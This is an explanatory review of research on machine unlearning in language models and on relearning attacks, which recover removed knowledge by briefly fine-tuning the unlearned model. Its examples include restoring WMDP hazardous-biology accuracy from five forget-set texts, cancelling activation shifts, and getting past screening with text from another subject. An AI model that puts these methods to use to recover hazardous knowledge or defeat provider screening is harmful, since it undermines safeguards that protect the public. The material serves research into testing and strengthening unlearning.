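# Relearning attacks on unlearned language models, and what a weight-space bound on the attacker guarantees

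## What does unlearning promise, and what is a relearning attack?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a model learned in training, such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or virology that would help somebody build a weapon. A developer could delete the documents that contain it and train a new model from scratch, but for a large language model that costs far too much to do on request. Unlearning methods instead make a short series of changes to the finished model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training). The developer hopes that the resulting unlearned model behaves as though the documents had never been in the training data.

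A relearning attack tests that hope. The attacker trains the unlearned model a little further on a small amount of text and checks whether the removed knowledge comes back. It often does. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, have since derived an upper limit on what such an attacker can gain, assuming the attacker's training moves the weights only a limited distance.

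### Why remove knowledge at all

According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the field grew out of privacy regulation and the need to remove particular training examples from deployed systems, well before language models became its main concern. Europe's data-protection law contains a "right to be forgotten", and Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, list Californian and Canadian counterparts. As examples of legal pressure on developers, they note that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024 (a court later overturned the decision) and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyrighted articles.

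Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the hazardous knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal) can extract it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model is safer because the knowledge would no longer be there for a jailbreak to extract.

That argument only works if unlearning removes the knowledge. If unlearning only makes the knowledge harder to access, the unlearned model is in much the same position as the one that refuses. Deeb and Roger define removal precisely. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the resulting weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been the other one. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between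 the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. This is a demanding standard, and Deeb and Roger concede that making the information sufficiently hard to access could be enough for safety.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

A removal request divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The standard for judging an unlearned model is the retain-only reference, a model trained on the retain set alone.

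Exact unlearning must produce each possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data would. The formal definition uses probabilities because training is random. One way to meet it without retraining the whole model is to split the data into shards, train a component on each, and retrain only the component whose shard contained the deleted item. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that researchers often treat exact unlearning as the "gold standard", but that it requires much more computation and storage than approximate methods, which have no formal guarantees.

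Nearly everything people do to large language models is approximate. Most of these methods train the model further to lower a combined loss, which Xu and colleagues write in roughly this form:

$$J(\theta)=\lambda_f L_f(\theta)+\lambda_r L_r(\theta)+\gamma\,\Omega(\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here θ denotes the weights being trained and θ₀ the original weights. The forget term L_f is small when the model has lost the knowledge in the forget set, the retain term L_r is small when the model still does well on the retain set, and the optional term Ω penalises drift from the original model. The coefficients λ and γ set the balance between these terms. Families of unlearning methods differ mainly in their choice of L_f.

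Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set, which makes the correct text less probable. With a retain term added, the method is called gradient difference. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) saw models start to produce gibberish after as few as two passes over the forget set, even when the method also used retain data.

Preference-style losses are adapted from techniques that train a model to prefer one answer over another. The best known, negative preference optimization (NPO), also lowers the probability of forget-set answers, but it gives each example less weight as that probability falls below the original model's. As a result, it does less damage to the rest of the model than plain gradient ascent.

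Representation methods change a model's internal activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps those on retain text close to their original values. In an early version of the WMDP paper, the method was called CUT and steered activations along a direction computed from "novice" and "expert" prompts. CUT reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%.

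Distillation methods train the model to match a chosen output distribution on forget-set prompts. UNDIAL, for example, uses a flattened version of a teacher model's predictions, so that the correct answer no longer stands out.

*SoK* (2025) sorts methods by what they are meant to do. It puts gradient ascent and NPO among those that aim to remove knowledge, and RMU among those that control behaviour and leave internal traces. But a method's aim doesn't show that it removed the knowledge. Neither does a low score on the forget set, since a model that has lost a fact and a model that has stopped producing it give the same wrong answers.

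### How the attack runs

The developer unlearns the whole forget set and releases the resulting model. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has this model but not the original model or the complete forget set. The attacker picks some text, fine-tunes the unlearned model on it, and then asks the model about forgotten items that the text does not contain.

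A relearning attack is informative only if it is tested on held-out forget items, which the attacker does not use for fine-tuning. Almost any model would repeat an answer it had just been fine-tuned on, whether or not its weights already contained that answer.

Hu and colleagues give the example of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose books include *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When asked to complete the list of his books, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers that mention only *Promise by the Seine*. When asked again, it answered *Le Petit Sultan*, which does not appear in the fine-tuning data.

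Deeb and Roger turned the same idea into a standard test. They divide a set of facts into five parts of 157, unlearn all five, fine-tune on four (628 facts) and measure accuracy on the fifth. They choose facts that reveal as little as possible about each other, such as the years of unconnected historical events. Their attacker tries six learning rates, with six passes over the data, and keeps the best result. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) keeps this 80/20 division and reports the difference in accuracy before and after the attack. Yin and colleagues use a much smaller attack, with twenty examples from the forget set.

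The attacker must also decide how much of the model to train. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA addition to it is the product of two thin matrices that together hold 65,536, about 0.4% as many. LoRA runs on modest hardware, and both Hu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues attack with it. A defence that holds against LoRA may still fail against full-parameter training, and the reverse has happened, so anyone who claims robustness should say which kind of training the claim covers.

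### What the attacker has to work with

Attackers differ most in the data they have. The best-equipped have part of the forget set, perhaps because a sample leaked or because they are specialists who know some of the dangerous facts and want the rest.

Other attackers have only public text on a related subject. Hu and colleagues attacked a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. They took 15 test questions, found public articles related to each, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, making sure that no paragraph directly answered any question in the evaluation. This kind of attacker is more worrying in one respect, because anyone with a search engine can find such public text.

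The least-equipped attacker has only text unrelated to the forgotten subject. Researchers call it benign relearning when training on data that contains none of the forgotten items brings the knowledge back, and unrelated text is the extreme case. Studies disagree on whether unrelated text works. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples from the forget set, or related to it, restored the knowledge in full, but unrelated samples did not. Using other unlearning methods, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that even "Lorem ipsum" filler recovered about as much as text about the books on a Harry Potter benchmark. Part of the difficulty is that "unrelated" can refer to subject matter or to wording. A question about a different author's full name has a different subject from the forgotten question but almost the same wording.

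The format of the fine-tuning text can affect the strength of a relearning attack, even when the facts are the same. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions with fine-tuning on raw documents, and found that the documents made the stronger attack on RMU.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model as well as their data. If the developer publishes the weights, the attacker can run any training procedure for as long as their hardware allows, and the developer can't intervene. If the model is available only through a fine-tuning service, the attacker uploads data and the provider does the training. The provider can screen the data, limit the number of steps, and (as Li and colleagues propose) run unlearning again after the customer's fine-tuning and before serving the model. A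 provider could therefore enforce the assumption that the attacker trains only gently, but for open weights that assumption is a guess about how much effort attackers will make.

### Telling recovery from teaching

If accuracy on the held-out items rises after the attack, some of the rise may be ordinary learning, because the fine-tuning could have taught the format of the questions or facts from which a model can guess the held-out ones. To find out how much, the experimenter fine-tunes the retain-only reference in exactly the same way. Any improvement in the reference must be new learning, because it was never trained on the forget set. Xu and colleagues require an "equally transformed reference" for every test that alters the model.

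In this invented example, the test has 100 held-out questions with four choices each, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. All three models get the same fine-tuning on twenty other items from the forget set.

| | Original model | Unlearned model | Retain-only reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90% | 30% | 28% |
| After fine-tuning | 92% | 75% | 36% |
| Rise, in points | 2 | 45 | 8 |

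Before the attack, the unlearned model looks excellent because it scores only two points from the reference. The same fine-tuning then raises its score by 45 points, to 75%, and the reference's by 8. Roughly 8 of the 45 points therefore come from what the fine-tuning teaches, and the other 37 come from recovering knowledge that was still in the weights. If the reference had risen to 73%, the unlearned model's 75% would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

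The subtraction is rough because it assumes that fine-tuning teaches both models equally well. An unlearned model with damaged general abilities may learn more slowly than the reference, in which case 37 points is an underestimate.

Deeb and Roger instead divide the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. In the example, this ratio is 75/92, or 82%. But the reference, which has nothing to recover, would still score 36/92, or 39%, so the baseline for this kind of ratio isn't zero.

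For knowledge from pretraining, building the reference model for this control is too expensive. Deeb and Roger instead rely on their facts being independent, so that fine-tuning on some should teach the model little about the others. They could check this directly for one dataset, a list of made-up random birthdays. A model that had never seen the list reached at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays after fine-tuning on the others, so the teaching effect was small. For their real-world facts, independence is a well-motivated assumption. The control matters even more when an experiment has no held-out items. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tunes and tests on the same forget set, so its results are meaningful only because a retrained model went through the same process for comparison.

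### The benchmarks and their measures

TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, uses invented knowledge so that the reference model takes little compute to train. Its dataset covers 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then has it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). The reference model needs only a second fine-tuning run that leaves those authors out. Maini and colleagues then test statistically whether the unlearned and reference models favour true answers over false ones to the same degree across the forget set. None of their four baseline methods passed on the smallest forget set. However, TOFU's knowledge comes from a brief fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such knowledge can be harder to recover than knowledge from pretraining, so a method may look more robust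 on invented facts than it would on real ones.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge the model already has from pretraining. Experts wrote four-choice questions on material close to dangerous knowledge and left out whatever they judged too sensitive to publish. *ICCU* (2026) gives the current counts as 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry; the early version of the WMDP paper had 4,157 in total. Results are reported as accuracy, usually alongside accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that shows what else the unlearning has damaged. Li and colleagues point out that a high WMDP score doesn't by itself mean a model is dangerous, since using such facts takes reasoning that the questions don't test.

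MUSE covers copyright and real text. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes one half as drawn from the Harry Potter books and the other from BBC news. MUSE tests separately whether the model can still reproduce passages word for word, answer questions about them, and perform on the retain set.

MUSE scores all of this with ROUGE-L, as TOFU does for its written answers. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order, with gaps allowed. TOFU uses the recall version, which divides the number of matching words by the length of the reference answer. For the reference answer "Her first novel was The Salt Road", the wrong answer "Her first novel was The Glass Road" matches six of seven words and scores 0.86, while the correct answer "The Salt Road was her first book" scores only 0.43. Because of shared phrasing, a model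 can also score well above zero without knowing the answers. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it had seen any of the invented authors, and 0.98 afterwards, so a post-attack ROUGE-L of 0.4 could mean almost no recovery.

Some experiments avoid this by checking only for a keyword, such as the author's full name. Yoon and colleagues do this, and count a partial name as a failure. Accuracy, ROUGE-L and keyword checks all measure the model's final answer. Yin and colleagues' bound concerns the answer margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct token (a word or piece of a word) and the most probable alternative. This margin can change a lot before the answer does.

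## How much comes back when an unlearned model is fine-tuned?

When researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on part of its forget set, the model usually regains most of the accuracy it had lost, and sometimes all of it. The exceptions mostly involve a model that unlearning had badly damaged or an attacker who had only unrelated text. Neither case is good evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge from the weights.

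### The experiments of 2024

Hu and colleagues attacked Phi-1.5, a small model that had unlearned ten TOFU authors through gradient ascent, and a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. In the Potter attack, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the fine-tuning text, then checked whether the model would produce the name Hermione Granger. On both benchmarks, the attack recovered the missing keyword more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. On TOFU, the success rate also fell when the attack continued past 40 fine-tuning steps.

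They also built a toy case in which they controlled how strongly the model had learned the forgotten item. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. The attacker's text always stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared in it. When the original lists contained the pair seven times, the attacked model produced it on 8% of prompts after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When they contained it once, 17 steps recovered nothing. So the fine-tuning could only revive an association that earlier training had made strong.

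To test hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues removed the answer choices from 70 WMDP questions and had a language model score the free-text answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B originally scored 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered its score to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2, recovering 83 to 85% of the lost points. However, the score reflects how relevant an answer looks, and gradient ascent can leave a model writing broken text, so part of the rise may come from restored fluency. Recovery also depends on the test used. On a model unlearned with RMU, their attack easily restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

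### Why independent facts separate hidden from removed

Deeb and Roger designed their test so that a high score could have only one source. Let Y be the answer to a held-out question, T the facts the attacker trains on, and U(θ) the unlearned weights. The attacker produces the attacked model from U(θ) and T, plus some randomness that has nothing to do with Y. No computation can create information about Y that its inputs lack, so

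$$I(\text{attacked model};Y)\;\le\;I(U(\theta),T;Y)\;=\;I(T;Y)+I(U(\theta);Y\mid T)$$

where I is mutual information. Because the facts are independent, the term I(T;Y) is close to zero. If the attacked model still answers well above chance, the last term must be positive, meaning that the unlearned weights still carried the answer.

Training on T helps recover the held-out facts because the developer unlearned both together. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency not to answer such questions, training it to answer some of them can remove that tendency for all of them.

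Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning on facts they knew to be hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays while freezing the later half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze the earlier half, which now stored the birthdays, and unlearned some of them by changing only the later half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays but stayed at 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays then raised accuracy on the held-out ones to 83%. So the attack can recover hidden facts, even when only some people's birthdays are hidden.

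Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The forget sets were the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They unlearned the facts as plain text but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions. For unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same fine-tuning, for every method and forget set. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. The attack still restored a high score on the years when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

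Deeb and Roger chose the best learning rate and the best of the six passes by accuracy on the held-out facts themselves, which slightly favours the attacker. With two runs of 157 questions, sampling error can also reach about 5.5 points. Neither effect is large enough to turn 88% into a success for unlearning.

The test is much less informative when recovery is low. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not bring the facts back even though they were all still there. On the invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, the model unlearned with RMU still recovered well, but those unlearned with the other two methods recovered to less than 35% of the original's score. If the original scored near 100%, that is hardly better than the 31.2% reached by a model that had never seen the list. The facts could really have been removed,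 but Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they tried only one such dataset.

### Collapse and recovery in Yi-6B

In practice, a developer would receive removal requests one after another. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied up to 100 successive requests to the open model Yi-6B, with paper abstracts and computer code as the forget data, and then briefly fine-tuned it on the accumulated forget set. Unlearning by gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning raised it to 80.0%. At 3×10⁻⁵, accuracy fell to zero and relearning raised it only to 2.1%.

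The 80.0% is unlikely to be ordinary learning, even though the attacker in this experiment trains on the same text that the test uses, because scores on other material recovered too. Accuracy on the retain set, which the attacker did not train on, had fallen from 65.5% to 6.2% and returned to 65.0%. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had fallen from 39.6% to zero and returned to 39.9%. A brief fine-tune on abstracts and code does not teach a model to solve maths problems, so the ability must have survived in the weights. Xu, Yue and colleagues also report that a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

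The 2.1% is not evidence of deletion either, because that model had lost its other abilities too. It could not learn the text the attacker was fine-tuning it on, and its accuracy on the retain set was 1.8%. A model trained without the forget set would have kept those abilities.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on the number of unlearning requests as well as the learning rate. After only six requests at 3×10⁻⁵, relearning brought forget-set accuracy from 36.3% back to 70.5%, so the damage builds up over requests. The outcome also depends on the model and the data. Yi-6B recovered completely after 100 requests at 5×10⁻⁶, but Qwen-2.5-7B, unlearning mathematical text, scored zero on GSM8K after the same number of requests at the same rate and stayed there after relearning. After six requests, relearning brought Qwen from zero back to 77.8%, close to its original 80.1%.

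Xu, Yue and colleagues tried other ways of getting the knowledge back from models that had collapsed but could still recover. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, five worked examples from the forget set placed in the prompt, and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) all failed. They argue that these methods change the weights little or not at all, and so cannot repair the model's internal representations. We can't infer that the same methods would fail on unlearned models that still work, because a jailbreak has little to exploit in a model that can't answer anything.

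### Five texts against representation misdirection

*Beyond Forgetting* covers RMU's family of unlearning methods, including versions that push the activations towards a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, instead of in a random direction. The original Zephyr-7B scored 63.9% on WMDP's biology questions, and four versions unlearned this way scored between 26% and 30%, close to chance.

Fine-tuning on just five texts from the forget set raised the random-direction version's score from 26.8% to 59.0%. That is about 410 more correct answers on 1,273 questions, too many for five texts to have taught it. The other versions recovered less. The refusal version reached 44.8% and the sentiment version 29.1%, while the truthfulness version fell from 29.7% to 25.3%. The paper, which tested fine-tuning on 5 to 1,000 texts, describes the knowledge as fully recovered after a small number, but with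 five texts this is true of only some of its models.

The truthfulness version still had the biology knowledge, however. A different attack, which cancels the shift that unlearning had produced in the activations, raised its biology score to 62.8%. Cancelling the shift adds no biology to the weights, so the answers must have been there when fine-tuning on the five texts failed to bring them out. That fine-tuning also harmed the model more generally, cutting its MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%. Most attackers couldn't run the other attack, because it requires the original model for comparison.

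As with Yi-6B, attacks through the prompt did worse than attacks on the weights. Adding an optimised string of text before the question raised the refusal version to 41.4% but left the other three versions at or below 33.1%.

### What a single attack strength can tell

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied the same amount of relearning to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the rise in WMDP accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Six gained at most 1.2 points, but unlearning had barely changed three of these models and had destroyed the other three. Ranking methods by how little accuracy came back would still put these six at the top.

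The remaining five models, made with RMU, a variant called Adaptive-RMU, and three preference-style methods, gained between 5.9 and 30.2 points. RMU gained 27.4 and Adaptive-RMU 30.2. By a rough calculation, relearning restored nearly all the accuracy that RMU had removed. Unlearning had removed 55 to 59% of the destroyed models' original accuracy and left them at chance. If chance is 25%, the original accuracy was between 56% and 61%. RMU had removed 48.4% of that, or 27 to 29 points. The low end of the range is harder to interpret, because one of the preference-style methods had lowered accuracy by only 9.3% of its original value, which left little to regain.

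Ataee and Triantafillou also tested whether a model's internals predict how much it will recover. Using text from the forget domain, they measured how much unlearning had changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to each weight. Models with larger changes tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11). This is suggestive, but 11 versions of one model are a small sample, and the destroyed models had large changes and recovered almost nothing.

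Because the attack had one fixed budget, each gain is only a lower limit on what an attacker could get. When Deeb and Roger attacked a defence built specifically to resist fine-tuning, they searched more widely for good attack settings than in their main tests and recovered as much as they got from fine-tuning the original model. The truthfulness version in *Beyond Forgetting* would have looked successful if testing had stopped at five texts. A fixed budget still allows a fair comparison of methods, but a method that does well at one attack strength may do badly at another.

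### The results side by side

The table gives scores before and after relearning, with the original model's score where the study reports one on the same scale.

| Study | Unlearned model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | Related public text | 1.67 of 10 | 5.2 of 10 | 5.92 of 10 |
| Deeb and Roger | Llama 3 8B, three methods | 628 independent facts | Varies | At least 88% of the original's score | 100% by definition |
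| Xu, Yue and colleagues | Yi-6B, gradient ascent, rate 5×10⁻⁶ | Whole forget set | 9.1% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| Xu, Yue and colleagues | Yi-6B, gradient ascent, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | Whole forget set | 0.0% | 2.1% | 78.9% |
| Xu, Yue and colleagues | Yi-6B, selective weight updates | Unrelated text | 27.8% | 31.5% | 78.9% |
| *Beyond Forgetting* | Zephyr-7B, random direction | Five forget-set texts | 26.8% | 59.0% | 63.9% |
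| *Beyond Forgetting* | Zephyr-7B, truthfulness direction | Five forget-set texts | 29.7% | 25.3% | 63.9% |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | One fixed budget | – | 27.4 points higher | – |

Only two pairs of rows allow a direct comparison. The two gradient-ascent rows for Yi-6B differ only in learning rate, and the two rows for *Beyond Forgetting* differ mainly in the direction of the push. Hu and colleagues' row gives a judge's rating of free-text answers, which can't be converted into accuracy. Deeb and Roger's 88% is a ratio, not an accuracy. The Yi-6B rows that use the whole forget set have no held-out items, so their 80.0% isn't comparable to the 59.0% reached with five texts. The last row uses WMDP accuracy, as *Beyond Forgetting* does, but it averages two subjects and uses a different model and budget.

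### Does unrelated text work?

The results conflict most sharply over whether fine-tuning on unrelated text brings back unlearned knowledge. It did in Yoon and colleagues' experiments with "Lorem ipsum" filler, but not in *Beyond Forgetting*, which used ordinary Wikipedia articles.

Xu, Yue and colleagues state in their introduction that fine-tuning on unrelated data can rapidly restore forgotten knowledge, citing earlier papers by Lo and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues. According to Hu and colleagues, neither paper is a clear example of this. Lynch and colleagues tested Harry Potter knowledge after fine-tuning on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the test questions, and Lo and colleagues studied models with pruned neurons, not unlearned models. The experiments by Xu, Yue and colleagues also contrast with the claim in their introduction, since retain-set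 and unrelated text restored the model more slowly than forget-set text did.

Their most resistant model was a Yi-6B that had unlearned through updates to only its most influential weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated text raised its forget-set accuracy from 27.8% to 31.5%, and fine-tuning a similar model on retain-set text raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the qualifier is warranted because the attackers in these two tests had no forget-set text. The larger gain from retain-set text doesn't show that it is the better attack, because the model fine-tuned on unrelated text had unlearned at twice the learning rate and may have been harder to restore.

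Hu and colleagues' name-list experiment falls in between. Fine-tuning on gibberish brought back "Anthony Mark" on 9% of 100 prompts, compared with none before the attack and 100% for English text ending in "Anthony". That rate is too high to be luck but far from full recovery, so a paper could fairly describe the result as unrelated text either restoring knowledge or failing to restore it.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the conflict by itself, because Xu, Yue and colleagues saw the same resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated text in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B as in Yi-6B. The unlearning method is harder to rule out, because Yoon and colleagues used different ones. Still, resistance appears after both representation misdirection and a variant of gradient ascent, so it isn't limited to one family of methods. The same fine-tuning succeeded against representation misdirection when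 the text came from the forget set, so the attack wasn't too weak in general.

Test design explains more. The Wikipedia text in *Beyond Forgetting* came from the same collection that served as the retain set during unlearning. The developers of that model had therefore trained it to process such text just as the original did. Fine-tuning on more of it would find little to correct, and so would have little reason to disturb whatever was blocking the biology. Ordinary prose from a source that played no part in unlearning might work better, although the paper's results can't settle that. (In vision models, retained data alone has been enough to revive forgotten classes, so even this explanation may not carry over to every setting.)

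Another result in *Beyond Forgetting* fits this account. Fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts raised the random-direction version's biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, almost as far as five biology texts did. The model had unlearned both subjects together, with the same kind of push to its activations, and undoing the push for one seems to have undone it for the other, even though the subjects are unrelated. The effect was much weaker in the versions that used a concept direction, whose biology scores reached at most 34.3%. A provider that screens customers' fine-tuning data would therefore need to look for everything in the forget set, not only the subject it is most worried about.

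"Unrelated" texts can also differ in form. In the name-list experiment, fine-tuning on lists of English female names, which the model had not unlearned, brought the pair back 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" brought it back only 9% of the time, the same as gibberish, even though it contained the cue. Resemblance in form, including sentence structure, may matter more than a shared subject or word.

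A better test would fine-tune copies of one unlearned model for the same number of steps on retain-set text, fresh prose, filler, and text that copies the forget set's form but not its subject. It would also fine-tune the retain-only reference in the same ways, to show how much of any rise in forget-set performance comes from new learning rather than recovery. None of these studies did all of that. For now, unrelated text looks like a weak attack on most of the models tested, but Yoon and colleagues' filler result is a good reason not to rely on that.

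## Why does so little fine-tuning bring it back?

If a few steps of fine-tuning bring knowledge back, unlearning only added something that kept the model from using it. Researchers disagree about why that addition is so easy to undo. Some point out that unlearning barely moves the weights. Others blame which weights it changes, the directions in which it pushes the model's activations, or the repetitive wording of forget sets. Each of these four explanations has led to a defence, and how well the defence works is evidence about the explanation. Yin and colleagues have another explanation, based on the answer margin, and some other defences flatten the loss around the unlearned weights.

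### Unlearning barely moves the weights

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. They trained ResNet-18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and then had it unlearn 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures. They chose atypical airplanes because a competent model recognises a typical one even if it never trained on that picture, which leaves nothing to recover.

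The retrained reference classified slightly under half of the atypical airplanes correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models, including the reference, on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100% in the models unlearned with three of the methods but did not change in the reference, so the fine-tuning had recovered knowledge left over from the original training.

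Their explanation is that the unlearned weights are still too close to the original ones. They measure closeness by L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to millions of weights:

$$d=\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

The original weights θ₀ fit the retain set very well. If the unlearned weights θ_u are nearby, training on the retain set can move them back towards θ₀, and the forgotten pictures return as a side effect.

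Two models can have similar weights and still have low-accuracy models between them, so Siddiqui and colleagues also tested linear mode connectivity. They mixed the two sets of weights, (1−α)θ₀ + αθ_u, and measured accuracy as α went from 0 to 1. If accuracy collapses partway, there is a barrier between the models. They found a barrier between the original and the retrained reference, but none between the original and a model unlearned with SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original's.

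The methods that moved the weights least were also the easiest to reverse. Two older methods, which fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights, moved them further and resisted relearning better. To test the effect of distance, Siddiqui and colleagues built methods that deliberately increase it. One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves the model by roughly 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Another adds a term to the training loss that rewards distance from the original model. Both resisted relearning much better than existing methods. A third method created a barrier without much distance and did less well, so distance was the better predictor.

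The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so it is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from distance itself. Scrambling every weight and then training on the retain set is a little like retraining from a damaged starting point, and retraining is known to work.

This is the distance the developer covers, whereas Yin and colleagues' bound limits the attacker's.

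### Distance doesn't count which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested the distance explanation on language models and found easy ways to make it predict wrongly. They added random noise to the weights in Qwen2.5-14B's MLP blocks (the layers that transform each token separately) until the model was 404 units from the original. Their own defence moved the same model 443 units. Judged by distance alone, the two resulting models should be about equally robust. But the noisy model still scored 56.2% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, down from 58.3%, so it had hardly unlearned anything.

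Their results on TOFU contain an even clearer counterexample. The next table shows versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model that had unlearned 20 authors, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the preceding part. Utility combines several scores on material the model should keep.

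| Model | Distance from original | Utility before attack | Extraction strength before | Extraction strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only reference | 3.3 | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 0.442 | 0.082 | 0.512 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.402 | 0.096 | 0.396 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.577 | 0.056 | 0.701 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.275 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 111.3 | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.121 |

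The reference model is by far the hardest to make recover the forgotten knowledge, yet it is only 3.3 units from the original. Selective pruning, an older method that removes neurons more active on forget text, moved the model about 37 times as far, and the pruned model still recovered more. So a model can lack the forgotten knowledge and still be close to the original, at least when a brief fine-tuning put the knowledge there, as in TOFU. The barrier test couldn't rank the models either, because Chen and colleagues found no barrier in any of the 42 usable models outside the selective-pruning family.

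Chen and colleagues argue that robust unlearning should change weights that matter for the forget set and leave alone those that matter for the retain set. This is because the gradient for a weight in a linear layer is an error signal multiplied by the activity of the input channel that feeds it. If that channel is inactive on retain text, fine-tuning on that text can't change the weight, so the developer's edit to it stays.

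They turn this into a score called the forget-retain alignment gap. For the weight W_ij, which connects input channel j to output i, let x_j^f and x_j^r be the channel's average activity on forget and retain text. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the importance scores are

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

With D holding the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the gap is

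$$\text{gap}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

The cosine measures how closely two patterns match, regardless of their size. Suppose a layer has two weights, both of size 0.5. The channel feeding the first is four times as active on forget text as on retain text, and the channel feeding the second is four times as active on retain text as on forget text. Then F = (2, 0.125) and R = (0.125, 2). If unlearning changes only the first weight, the gap between the change's cosine with F and its cosine with R is about 0.998 − 0.062 = 0.94. If unlearning changes both weights equally, the gap is zero. Making that equal change ten times larger multiplies the distance by ten but leaves the gap at zero.

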